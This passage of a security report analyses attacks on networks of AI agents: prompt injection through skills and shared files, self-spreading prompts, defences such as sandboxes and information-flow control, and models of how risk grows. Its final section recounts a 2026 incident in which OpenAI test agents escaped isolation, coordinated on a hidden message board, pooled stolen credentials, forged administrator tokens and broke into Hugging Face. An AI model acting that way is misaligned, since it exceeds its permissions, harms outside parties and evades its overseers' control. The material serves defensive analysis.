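ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk, as The Hacker News (2025) also reports. The reply is defensible in a narrow sense, because nothing malfunctioned and an administrator could have changed the settings. But AppOmni says many administrators don't know that the components behind agent discovery exist. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT, lists the case as research into a risk, not an incident.

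AppOmni recommends that a person approve each action by tools that can change records or send email. It also recommends splitting agents into teams by task, so that an agent that only reads tickets can't recruit one that changes them. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for this problem, but neither measure requires the product. Approval would probably have stopped the copying if the administrator had read the request carefully. But people would also have to check many harmless requests, and AppOmni doesn't measure how much work this creates or how often people approve a harmful one.

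### What the intruder leaves behind

Triedman and colleagues measured attempts to run code, and Lupinacci and colleagues measured successful connections to the attacker's computer, so both studies stop at the third of the four steps. The remote-control program that Lupinacci and colleagues used ran only in memory, so a restart would have removed it unless the attacker had used the connection to install something that would survive one.

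Several cases from 2025 and 2026 show what can last.

| What stays | Example | Why the usual clean-up may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled job | fake updaters on ClawHub registered one, according to Unit 42 | the job keeps running after someone deletes the skill |
| Changed instructions | two skills in *MalSkillBench* rewrote the agent's identity and goals | the file contains ordinary text, which the agent may read again in a later session |
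| Changed connection | the settings files that Google found redirected Claude Code's traffic | the agent still works |
| New dependency (outside code or data that a program needs) | the financial-advice skill fetched its links from the publisher | the installed file never changes |
| New token or role | an agent at ServiceNow granted the administrator role in a test | revoking the original token doesn't affect it |

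If Larkfield discovers the malicious project, it should therefore check more than the common folder. It needs to list the keys, jobs, settings and instruction files that the deployment agent could have changed, and compare each one with a copy from before the incident. This is easier if the agent can't change most of them.

### Self-spreading prompts

An instruction left in a shared file or mailbox can also reach other agents. Researchers first demonstrated this in 2024 with prompts that copied themselves. *Here Comes The AI Worm*, by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, described Morris II, an email that got an AI assistant to repeat the hostile text in its own messages. According to Triedman and colleagues, the test simulated a company where each email program had an assistant that could search earlier messages. The text spread between mailboxes and extracted confidential data, but its success depended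 on the model and on how the assistants retrieved old emails. Cohen and colleagues also built a filter to look for new emails too similar to earlier ones in the chain.

In *Prompt Infection*, also from 2024, Lee and Tiwari did the same with agents that pass work to one another. Triedman and colleagues report that with GPT-4o, the infected systems carried out harmful actions, such as stealing data and creating malware, in more than 80% of cases. Lee and Tiwari suggested labelling messages from other agents, but Lupinacci and colleagues consider this insufficient on its own.

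Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. The 2025 experiments showed that hostile text can get agents to run programs even if the text doesn't copy itself. Running programs does more damage than forwarding an email. The 2026 ClawHub campaigns affected real users, but people published those skills, and the skills didn't publish more. The Shai-Hulud 2 malware used conventional code rather than a prompt. None of these cases involved a prompt spreading itself through real companies. Whether such a prompt could keep spreading would depend largely on how likely each agent is to pass the takeover on.

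### Running received code without tokens

A sandbox is a closed-off environment for running code. If Larkfield's deployment agent ran the attached project in a sandbox with no tokens, the script couldn't create a key for the hosting account. Larkfield could then delete the sandbox, along with any scheduled job or changed file inside it. This would block the third step and, in most cases, the fourth.

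An isolated container might protect the rest of the computer, but agents could still leak any data inside it. To show this, Triedman and colleagues tested data theft on CrewAI, using malicious text that told the agents to collect a user's personal details and send them out. The agents did so in 23–65% of runs when the text was in a local file and in 3–27% when it was on a web page, depending on the models.

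Restricting the agent to a single tool also helps, but less reliably. Lupinacci and colleagues gave three models, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, only a tool that tests whether a network address responds. All three still passed a malicious command to the tool along with the address when the attack came from the user or a document. None did when it came from another agent, because the executing agent picked out only the address.

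That protection disappeared when the researchers replaced the tool with a file-search program that can also run commands on the files it finds. The attack then worked on all three models, including when it came through a peer agent. A tool's name doesn't reliably show what it can do, so someone has to check every option it accepts.

A sandbox also has to return a result, which the deployment agent reads. Suppose the project prints a false error message that it needs the hosting token to finish. The sandbox keeps the token away from the script, but the agent may supply it after reading the message, much as the coordinators in Triedman and colleagues' test responded to a false error. A successful run doesn't prove the code is safe either, because the code may behave differently in production, where it has access to real secrets.

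### Signed origin and restricted traffic

A digital signature lets the receiver check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. It would help against copies of well-known skills, because the copier couldn't sign in the original publisher's name, but it helps less against new publishers. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that no marketplace ties a skill to a verified identity, so nobody could have told the twelve accounts in the ClawHub campaign from honest newcomers in advance. Even with verified identities, a signature would show only who was responsible for the code.

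A company can also approve one exact version of a skill and refuse later ones until someone reviews them. This would stop the tactic Zenity Labs found, in which attackers add malicious code to a skill after people have started using it. It wouldn't stop the financial-advice skill, whose signed file could stay the same while the publisher changed the data on its server.

An ordinary signature from the last agent to send a file also doesn't show where the file originally came from. The coding agent did send the request to run the stranger's project, so its signature would be valid. But the deployment agent would need to know that the project originally came from a public bug report, and that information has to travel with the file.

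Restricting outbound traffic limits what malicious code can fetch and where it can send data. Larkfield could let each agent contact only the services it needs. The fake prerequisites on ClawHub had to download a program from elsewhere, and the remote-control programs in both experiments had to connect to the attacker, so a strict list of permitted destinations would have stopped many of these attacks.

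Attackers can still use destinations that a company allows. Google's malicious task file fetched its code from GitHub, which Larkfield's coding agent could hardly work without. Unit 42 reports that one group of skills sent stolen cryptocurrency keys through the messaging service Telegram. In AppOmni's test, the confidential text never left ServiceNow, so a rule for outbound traffic would have had no effect. Unit 42 recommends comparing each skill's connections with its documentation. This comparison can reveal an undocumented server but not the misuse of a documented one.

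### Separating data from instructions

Two systems from 2025 try to prevent outside text from changing what an agent does. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues present the first, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. The other reads emails, files and web pages but cannot call tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

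Suppose an engineer at Larkfield asks the coding agent to summarise the bug report and save the summary. The first model plans these two steps before anything reads the report. If the report contains an instruction to run the attached project, the second model may repeat it in the summary, but it can't add a step to the program. The rules can also stop the program from sending data from a confidential file to an outside address.

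An agent using CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. But CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't trigger an action that the rules forbid. This protection depends on someone writing good rules, and it doesn't stop outside text from making a summary false.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues, describes the second system, FIDES. FIDES attaches two labels to each piece of data, one for whether it comes from a trusted source and one for who may see it. Anything derived from that data gets the same labels or stricter ones. FIDES can store untrusted text without showing it to the model that plans the work, and a separate model can answer narrow questions about the text, such as whether a ticket is urgent. If the planning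 model does read the text, FIDES treats its later decisions as untrusted and blocks tool calls that require a trusted source.

Both systems have trouble with tasks where outside text should determine the next action. For example, an engineer may want an agent to follow the installation instructions in a new project. A strict rule blocks safe instructions along with malicious ones, and a loose rule allows both. For the same reason, a fixed plan is a good defence against the false error message, but it also stops an agent from responding to a real one.

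AgentDojo tests a single agent, so its results don't show how well either system would protect Larkfield's five agents. The labels would have to stay with a file when the coding agent saves it in the common folder and the deployment agent opens it. If the folder doesn't store the labels, the deployment agent can't use them to tell the stranger's project from other Larkfield files.

Larkfield can also control lasting changes to its systems, even if it never adopts CaMeL or FIDES. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra advise companies to define which agent-facing files a repository may contain and to review changes to them before they take effect. Larkfield could likewise require a person to approve each new key, role and scheduled job. These changes are much rarer than ordinary tool calls, so the approvals would cause little delay. An intruder could still misuse the deployment agent's access while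 the malicious code was running, but would find it harder to keep that access afterwards.

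## Why exposure grows with the number of connected agents

Suppose Larkfield grows from five agents to twenty, and each new agent has tokens for three systems of its own. The risk should quadruple if the agents can't communicate, but it may grow faster if they can, because an intruder can use one agent to reach the others. The growth depends on how many copies of each token exist, how many agents an intruder can take over, and how many systems each takeover gives access to.

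There seem to be no reliable estimates of the probabilities for real companies. The values for Larkfield are guesses, so they show how quickly the risk grows but not how large it is.

### Copies of one token

The cloud hosting key that an engineer pasted into the coding agent's chat might now be in seven places: the chat, the harness's log, a script, the agent's note, the code repository, an error log and a backup. If each of k copies has a chance r of leaking in a given month, independently of the others, the chance that at least one leaks is

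1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

With seven copies and r = 1%, this is about 7% a month and 57% over a year, compared with 11% over a year for a single copy.

In practice, some copies are much riskier than others. A copy in a public bug report is almost certain to leak, so the other six add little to the risk. Copies on the same laptop tend to leak together, which brings the total risk below 57%. Replacing the key every month doesn't reduce the 57% if people and agents make seven copies of each new key, but it gives a thief at most a month to use a stolen key.

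If n agents have s tokens each and send all of them to one another, the number of copies rises from ns to n²s. With three tokens each, five Larkfield agents would hold 75 copies instead of 15, and twenty would hold 1,200 instead of 60. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared four to ten peers but didn't measure this growth.

### Takeovers and the systems they open

Let p be the chance that an intruder takes over a given agent from outside within a year, for example through a malicious email. If n agents are isolated from each other and each can access s systems, intruders get into an average of nps systems a year. With s = 3 and p = 2%, that is 0.3 systems for five agents and 1.2 for twenty.

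Now suppose that every takeover spreads to all the other agents. The chance of at least one takeover is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and a single one opens all ns systems, so the average becomes

ns(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ).

The formula gives 1.44 exposed systems for five agents and 19.9 for twenty. When np is small, it is close to n²ps, because there are about np takeovers on average and each one exposes ns systems.

Connecting agents increases the damage from a takeover. An attacker who takes over one isolated agent gains access to three systems, while one who takes over an agent in a connected group of twenty gains access to 60. The chance of a takeover is the same whether or not the agents are connected, at about 10% for five agents and 33% for twenty.

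The average loss can't keep growing quadratically for long, because an intruder can't get into more than ns systems. With 100 connected agents, the chance of at least one takeover a year is already 87%, and the average loss is 260 of 300 systems. Beyond that point, doubling the number of agents only slightly more than doubles the average loss.

The number of possible links between agents also grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, from 10 pairs among five agents to 190 among twenty. This is a weaker argument, because a link adds to the risk only if a token or a harmful instruction can pass along it.

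### The threshold for spread

In the worst case, a takeover always spreads from one agent to its peers. If it instead spreads to each peer with probability q, the first of n connected agents takes over (n − 1)q others on average, each of those takes over about as many more, and so on. With twenty agents and q = 2%, (n − 1)q is 0.38, so one takeover reaches about 1 + 0.38 + 0.38² + … ≈ 1.6 agents, including the first.

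If (n − 1)q is above 1, each round of takeovers tends to be larger than the last until few agents are left to take over. The table shows the average number of systems an intruder gets into, again with s = 3 and p = 2%.

| Agents | No spread | q = 2% | Certain spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 19.9 |
| 100 | 6.0 | about 190 | 260 |

At q = 2%, the threshold is 51 agents. A group of 20 is well below it, and its losses are much closer to those of isolated agents than to the worst case. In a group of 100, one takeover reaches more than 60 agents on average. The highest safe value of q falls as the group grows, from 25% for five agents to about 5% for 20 and 1% for 100. A filter between agents that is good enough for Larkfield today may therefore be inadequate after it expands.

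The threshold isn't sharp in a small group. With twenty agents and q = 10%, (n − 1)q is 1.9, but there is still a 14% chance that the first agent takes over no other agent.

The value of q also depends on how long a takeover lasts. If an agent has a 2% chance each week of passing the takeover to a given peer, the chance over 12 weeks is 22%. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of self-spreading attacks, assumes that an agent has five active peers and that cleanup frees 5% of the affected agents per round of messages. An agent thus stays affected for about 20 rounds on average, and the projected spread is 21 to 32 times the threshold value. Much of this comes from the slow cleanup, so Larkfield could reduce the spread considerably by finding and resetting affected agents sooner.

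The effect of adding links depends on how much each link carries. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) derives a similar threshold for false claims that pass between agents. If every link carries a fixed amount of exposure, the spread grows with the number of links. If each agent instead divides a fixed amount of communication among its peers, each link carries less as links are added, and the threshold doesn't depend on the network's density.

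Niu and colleagues tested the first case with six copies of the model grok-4.3, one of which started with a false claim. That agent convinced an average of 0.67 others when each agent had two links, 1.33 with four links and 1.67 with five. Each exposed neighbour accepted the claim a third of the time in all three setups, so the difference came from the number of neighbours. In 12 tasks that the researchers followed to the end, the share of the other agents that accepted the claim rose from 20% with two links to 33% with four or five. The test is small, and it is easier to get an agent to accept a false claim than to run an intruder's command.

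Keeping some links between agents lets them compare answers and correct one another's mistakes. In an idealised network of 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time, every agent needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time.

Files can spread a takeover between agents that have no direct connection. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants that couldn't message one another or read one another's memory, but whose users exchanged documents. In the larger simulations with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, a hostile instruction reached 60–80% of the assistants, through up to eight hand-offs. The researchers had tuned the instruction for each model, and their main attack needed assistants that could send files to an outside service. At Larkfield, the common folder could spread an instruction in the same way as the exchanged documents.

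### Where a token can go: the take-grant model

The value of q describes how likely something is to spread. An older question is whether a token could ever get from one agent to another at all. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, answered it for the take-grant model, which represents a computer system as points joined by arrows. The points are active parties, such as users or agents, and passive objects, such as files. An arrow shows the rights that one has over another. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules for changing them:

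- **Take:** an agent with the "take" right over another party can copy any right that party has.
- **Grant:** an agent with the "grant" right over another party can give it a copy of any right that the agent itself has.
- **Create:** an agent can create a new party or file and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** an agent can give up its own rights.

Lipton and Snyder showed that, in a system of active parties, an agent can obtain a right if and only if another agent has it and a chain of take or grant arrows connects the two. A computer can check this in time proportional to the size of the diagram, although the same question has no general solution for access systems with arbitrary rules. If the chain runs through passive objects, the directions of the arrows also matter.

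Between active parties, the directions don't matter, which is less obvious. Suppose Larkfield's coding agent may take rights from the support agent, but not the other way round. The repository token can still reach the support agent:

1. The support agent creates a folder that it can read and write to.
2. The coding agent takes the right to write to that folder.
3. The coding agent puts the repository token in the folder.
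4. The support agent takes the token out.

In *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, Bishop uses the term "island" for a group of active parties connected by rights to take or grant other rights. The system's rules allow every member of an island to get any right that another member has.

A single new link can greatly increase exposure if it joins two unconnected groups of agents. Suppose Larkfield split its agents into two such groups, with support, sales and finance in one, and coding and deployment in the other. The three agents in the first group could each get into nine systems, and the two in the second could each get into six, which makes 39 combinations of an agent and a system. One link between the groups would let all five agents get into all 15 systems, raising the total to 75.

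The model normally treats rights and information separately, since a person can read a document aloud to someone who isn't allowed to open it. Bishop points out that a capability is both a right and information, and that a copy works for whoever receives it. The same is true of a bearer token, so any channel that carries text can act as a grant arrow, unless the token requires proof of possession.

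The result covers only what could happen if all the parties cooperated, but Snyder also worked out how many of them have to act. Suppose a hostile agent may take from a second agent, which may take from a third. The hostile agent can copy the second agent's right to take from the third, and then copy the third agent's token, while the other two do nothing. If the agents are connected by grant rights instead, those that hold the token have to pass it on, so an intruder has to trick or take over each of them. Letting agents read one another's stored memory is therefore riskier, in this respect, than letting them send messages.

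*Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, concludes that the take-grant model can find security flaws in existing systems with suitable extensions. The basic model doesn't distinguish between receiving a message and having the authority to act on it. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) uses separate diagrams for who can send messages, who can approve an action and who can carry it out. A message link doesn't give the sender the right to approve a payment or use the payment tool. The link becomes dangerous when the receiving agent treats a message as approval, as agents in several experiments did.

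### Two harmless permissions that combine into a harmful one

An intruder may be able to steal data by combining the permissions of several agents, without moving a token. Larkfield's finance agent can read the payroll but can't email strangers, and its sales agent can email strangers but can't read the payroll. If the finance agent saves a salary list in the common folder and the sales agent attaches it to an email, salary data leaves the company, though neither agent could have sent it alone. OpenAI recommends testing permissions in combination for this reason, and also uses the example of access to sensitive data combined with the ability to send it outside.

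If the proportion of agents with each kind of access stays the same, the number of pairings between an agent that can read sensitive data and one that can send it out grows faster than the number of agents. If three of five agents can read the data and the other two can send it out, there are six pairings. With the same proportions among 20 agents, there are 12 readers and eight senders, which make 96 pairings.

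*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes this. One agent has ability A, another has ability B, and a forbidden result requires both. Each agent passes a test on its own, but together they can reach the forbidden result. Spera models this with a diagram whose arrows can start from several abilities at once, because arrows that each start from a single ability can't show that both are required. He acknowledges that security researchers have known about the problem for decades. He also reports that 42.6% of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks contained a step that needed several earlier results together. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure shows that combinations are common but is weak evidence about dangerous ones. Spera works for an AI company and has a provisional patent on his method.

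*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes agents that are unsafe only when paired with their match, like the two halves of a torn banknote. Each agent can pass a test alongside an agent that isn't its match, so a list of individually approved agents can't guarantee that any two of them are safe together. A monitor that read every agent's context would avoid much of the problem, but would be hard to set up when the agents belong to different companies.

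*Runaway Reaction* (2026) shows that if two skills are safe in combination, each is safe by itself, but two skills that are each safe alone can be harmful together. A marketplace that checks skills one at a time can therefore miss harmful combinations.

Data can combine in a similar way. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) gives an example in which one agent might know which customer numbers belong to which names, another which products were bought under each number, and a third which illnesses those products treat. An agent that questions all three can work out who is ill. Ogundoyin and Ikram confirmed no such case, but they didn't give their agents separate pieces of one secret.

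A company can review the combined output of several agents, instead of each contribution, before it takes effect. In controlled tests in *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), this reduced prohibited results from 86.0% to zero without blocking the permitted ones. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) proposes that the system mark any file written by an agent that has read sensitive data. Any agent that opens the file inherits the mark and cannot send data out or start programs until an authorised process has cleaned the file. The guarantee covers only channels that the system controls, so a copy that goes through an outside website would lose the mark.

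Defenders can also benefit when an attack depends on several conditions at once. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists five conditions for data theft by a compromised agent: access to a secret, a trigger, the authority to act, a way to send the data out and someone to receive it. If any one is missing, the theft fails. If each condition independently had a 50% chance of being met, all five would be met about 3% of the time.

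### Systems and flaws that agents share

The n²ps formula assumes that no two agents have tokens for the same system. If all twenty agents instead have tokens for the same three systems, an intruder gets into 1.0 systems on average whether or not the agents are connected, because taking over any one agent opens all three. If the 60 tokens cover 15 systems, with four agents holding tokens for each, the average is 1.2 systems when a takeover never spreads and 5.0 when it always does. Connecting the agents therefore multiplies the average by about four, compared with about 17 when every agent has its own systems.

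*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. A new agent may replicate existing authority, adding another party that can do the same things. Or the company may separate authority, so that two parties have to act together. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for example, an assistant started by the main agent has the same authority as the main agent. Ten such assistants give an intruder more ways in, but they don't give access to any additional systems.

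The formula also assumes that takeovers are independent, which is doubtful if all the agents run on the same model and one malicious text works on all of them. In the extreme case, there is a 2% chance that all twenty agents are taken over together and a 98% chance that none is. The average exposure is then 1.2 systems with or without connections, because isolating the agents doesn't protect them from a flaw they all share. If half of the 2% risk comes from a shared flaw and half from separate causes, the average is 1.2 systems for isolated agents and 11.4 for connected ones.

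Shared flaws weaken the case that connections multiply the risk, but they make it more likely that a company loses everything at once. They probably also increase q, since an attack that has worked on one agent is likely to work on the next.

### Coordinators and human approval

Many systems aren't fully connected. In a star-shaped network, workers communicate only with a coordinator. With twenty agents and q = 10%, a takeover that starts with a worker reaches 1.3 agents on average, and one that starts with the coordinator reaches 2.9. If all twenty could message one another, a takeover would reach more than 12 on average.

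In a star, the coordinator and workers usually send messages both ways, as they do in *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a study of how errors spread among five agents. Any worker can therefore reach any other in two steps. If the coordinator in a group of twenty accepted half of all hostile messages, and the workers obeyed half of its orders, a takeover that started with a worker would reach six agents on average. In earlier tests, coordinators often turned a false error message into an order to run code. A star helps only if the coordinator is harder to fool than an ordinary agent.

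Human approval can reduce q or stop the action at the end of the chain. If people rejected four out of five harmful requests between agents, a q of 10% would fall to 2%. With twenty agents, one takeover would then reach 1.6 agents on average instead of more than 12. Approval also limits an agent's "maximum completed effect", which OpenAI suggests companies look at. This is the most serious thing the agent can do before someone else has to make an independent decision.

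Chen, Jing and colleagues checked how often a second party is necessary, using a list of 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file. In the two Codex modes that include approval, 279 of the 597 possible outcomes needed a second party. In Full Access mode, the assistant could bring about all 599 alone.

The name of a mode can be misleading. The planning mode of the coding agent OpenCode blocks ordinary file editing, but the agent can still run commands that change files. In that mode it could cause the same 537 outcomes on its own as in the normal mode. In one of the two Codex approval modes, the second party is another language model. Chen, Jing and colleagues count that model as a separate participant, but if it has the same flaw as the assistant, the same text might fool both.

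### One agent with every token

Connected agents look less dangerous when compared with a single agent that holds all the tokens, which a company may well create if it doesn't divide the work. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), warns that collaboration between models expands the attack surface and helps intruders move from one area to another. But it also describes a single model as a single point of failure.

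Suppose one Larkfield agent has all 60 tokens. If the chance of a takeover is still 2%, the average loss is 1.2 systems, the same as for twenty isolated agents. But Larkfield now has a 2% chance of losing all 60 systems, rather than a 33% chance of losing some, usually three. Most companies would probably prefer the smaller, more frequent losses, which they are more likely to survive.

The 2% is also too low for the single agent, because that agent has to read all the emails, invoices and bug reports that the twenty agents would have shared between them. If the risks from these sources add up in the same way, the chance of a takeover is 33% and the average loss is 19.9 systems, the same as for twenty agents when every takeover spreads among them. On these assumptions, connecting specialised agents is no worse than using a single agent for everything. It is much better if q is low, with an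 average loss of 1.9 systems at q = 2%.

A company can lose this advantage even if its agents aren't connected. *CAPMAS* (2026), a proposal for limiting delegated access, warns against giving every specialised agent all of the user's permissions, because a fault in any one agent can then expose every service. If each of Larkfield's twenty agents had all 60 tokens, a single takeover would open everything, and the average would again be 19.9 systems.

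## How agents pooled credentials in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The worst case for Larkfield assumes that agents share access to everything they can get into. Agents at OpenAI came close to doing this in July 2026. While being tested on their ability to exploit security flaws, they got out of the environment meant to isolate them, wrote to one another on an improvised message board and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models and datasets. They got some credentials from public places, took others from the systems they entered, and posted many of them where other agents could find them.

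### The credential that OpenAI shared by design

The first credential involved in the incident was for Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran internally so that agents in the test environment could install software packages without the public internet. OpenAI's technical report explains that many workloads shared this credential by design, so the agents didn't have to steal it. From May, agents in separate runs also used it to leave notes for one another. The credential already allowed this, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw.

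Agents also began to use other people's tokens in May. On 13 May, an agent looking for a missing file used a Hugging Face user's token that was already public. On 26 May, agents found six more such tokens and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July break-in.

On 26 June, agents combined the shared credential with a flaw in Artifactory to get administrator access and created two administrator accounts. A monitoring alert the next day led responders to the test, but the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it.

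### Why the revocation of 5 July didn't end the activity

Artifactory stopped working late on 4 July under the agents' heavy use. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt Artifactory and removed the shared credential from new workloads. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the afternoon of 8 July agents were writing to one another through the rebuilt service.

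The revocation ended the agents' administrator access, but the permissions for installing packages were enough to leave messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

The agents that set up the new exchange ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier exchange was open, so the model may have learned to look for one. Many of the credentials that mattered next also belonged to other organisations and their users, so OpenAI couldn't have revoked them on 5 July even if it had known about them.

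### From 14 user tokens to production credentials

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on the platform. It confirmed that the accounts had write access and posted the tokens on the message board. Agents in later runs could then use the tokens without having to find or test them.

At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, an agent obtained credentials from Hugging Face's production environment, the systems that run its live service. The credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later. In a separate run, an agent used one from the board to get a cloud storage login, then reported that the login worked and which storage area it opened. An agent running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used a production credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

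Agents found other keys over the following two days. The times below are in UTC.

| Credential | When agents had it | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Key to Hugging Face's code repositories | 11 July, 19:32 | got into private source code on 13 July |
| Key to Hugging Face's VPN, which gives access to its internal network | 11 July, 20:18 | joined the network on 12 July at 22:59 |
| Hugging Face's signing material | by 12 July, 09:50 | forged a token and downloaded a private 731 MB file from a user's account |
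| Signing key for OpenAI's Artifactory | 13 July, 08:46 | forged an administrator token |

The agents could do more with the first two keys together than with either one alone. The VPN key let them get around the network restrictions protecting Hugging Face's code repositories, and they downloaded four private repositories. More than a day passed between the theft of the VPN key and its use. Hugging Face could have kept the agents off its internal network by replacing the key in that time, but only if it had noticed the theft.

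Narrow permissions stopped one GPT-5.6 Sol agent. It obtained temporary credentials for a single production server and could read information about that server, but Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

### Key material from an earlier run

On 19 July, agents from another internal model found signing-key material in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone in the environment could read without logging in. Earlier runs had left it there, together with what was needed to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. The new agents used these files to create an administrator token, and Artifactory accepted it. They didn't need to repeat the theft of 13 July or have the earlier agents still running.

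This was a separate evaluation run of a model that OpenAI doesn't intend to release and that played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI points out that agents that can create new administrator tokens don't need to keep a hidden program running in the system. Responders who looked only for such programs or for suspicious accounts could therefore have missed the agents' way back in.

Responders had little time to act manually. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets manager, including master keys for Artifactory and credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began to stop the runs at 17:37.

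### How many agents took part, and who counted them

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the full group posted more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the great majority never used the board. These figures don't show how many agents used a credential that another agent had posted.

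The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. Because there was so much material, the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small part of the communication. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

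Wijk and colleagues focused their investigation on 7 to 13 July, so the account of the revocation on 5 July and the reuse of the signing key on 19 July comes mainly from OpenAI's own report. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its key findings, but Wijk and colleagues didn't set out to confirm those findings.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. The company also said that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently linked to the benchmarks.

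### How matching credentials connected two investigations

When Hugging Face discovered the intrusion, it did not know whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

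The agents' habit of storing credentials together later helped the investigators. From 9 to 13 July, agents kept stolen credentials and other files in someone else's account at an outside storage service, using a login they had found in a public archive of pasted text. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from this account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response.

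*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI found out it was responsible. OpenAI's report more cautiously treats the match as a sign that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. Hugging Face supplied further evidence from its own investigation, which had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account.

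Early on 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and began to rebuild the affected systems. It later removed Artifactory from the test environment, leaving no server there that would accept a forged Artifactory administrator token.

The investigation could have created more copies of the credentials. Hugging Face used AI models to analyse the attack logs, which contained references to stolen credentials. It ran an openly available model on its own servers and says that, as a result, none of those credentials left its environment. But it had first tried commercial models run by other companies, which blocked the attack data. Hugging Face doesn't say in its disclosure whether the blocked requests contained credentials.

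### What pooling changed

The stolen credentials went through much the same stages as Larkfield's hosting key, but different agents could carry out different stages. One agent searched for credentials and tested them, another used the ones that worked, and a third started from what the second had found. Once an agent had written that a login worked and what it gave access to, agents who later read the message didn't have to repeat the search and testing.

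Pooling also makes rare finds more useful. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of finding a certain exposed token, the chance that at least one found it would be about 70%. On average, only 1.2 agents would find the token, but if one of them posted it in a shared place, all 1,200 could use it. Agents running on the same model may well search in the same places, which would lower the 70%.

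The board also kept credentials available after the run that found them had ended. A token that is only in an agent's context normally disappears when the session closes, but a posted one remains. On 19 July, the leftover material was useful to agents that had taken no part in collecting it. Stopping a misbehaving agent therefore isn't enough if it has written to a place that other agents read, such as Larkfield's common folder.

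A shared board connects all its readers, which also makes it easier for a group to pass the threshold for spread. The agents spread a joint project as well as credentials. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files on the board related to the attack on Hugging Face.

### Test conditions and ordinary deployments

OpenAI ran these tests to measure the most its models could do, so it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The models also lacked the instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products. The main model was a research prototype trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. In its public statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release this model. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also had reduced safeguards.

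The tasks were also unusual. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Office agents are rarely given impossible tasks, but they may well lack a file or permission they need. The agent that used a stranger's token on 13 May also lacked something it needed, though this happened during training rather than in a customer's system.

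After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would break into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the original when the model had the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI was testing its own safeguards, and the result compares two set-ups on the same cyber test. It doesn't measure how likely a company's agents are to collect or share tokens during office work.

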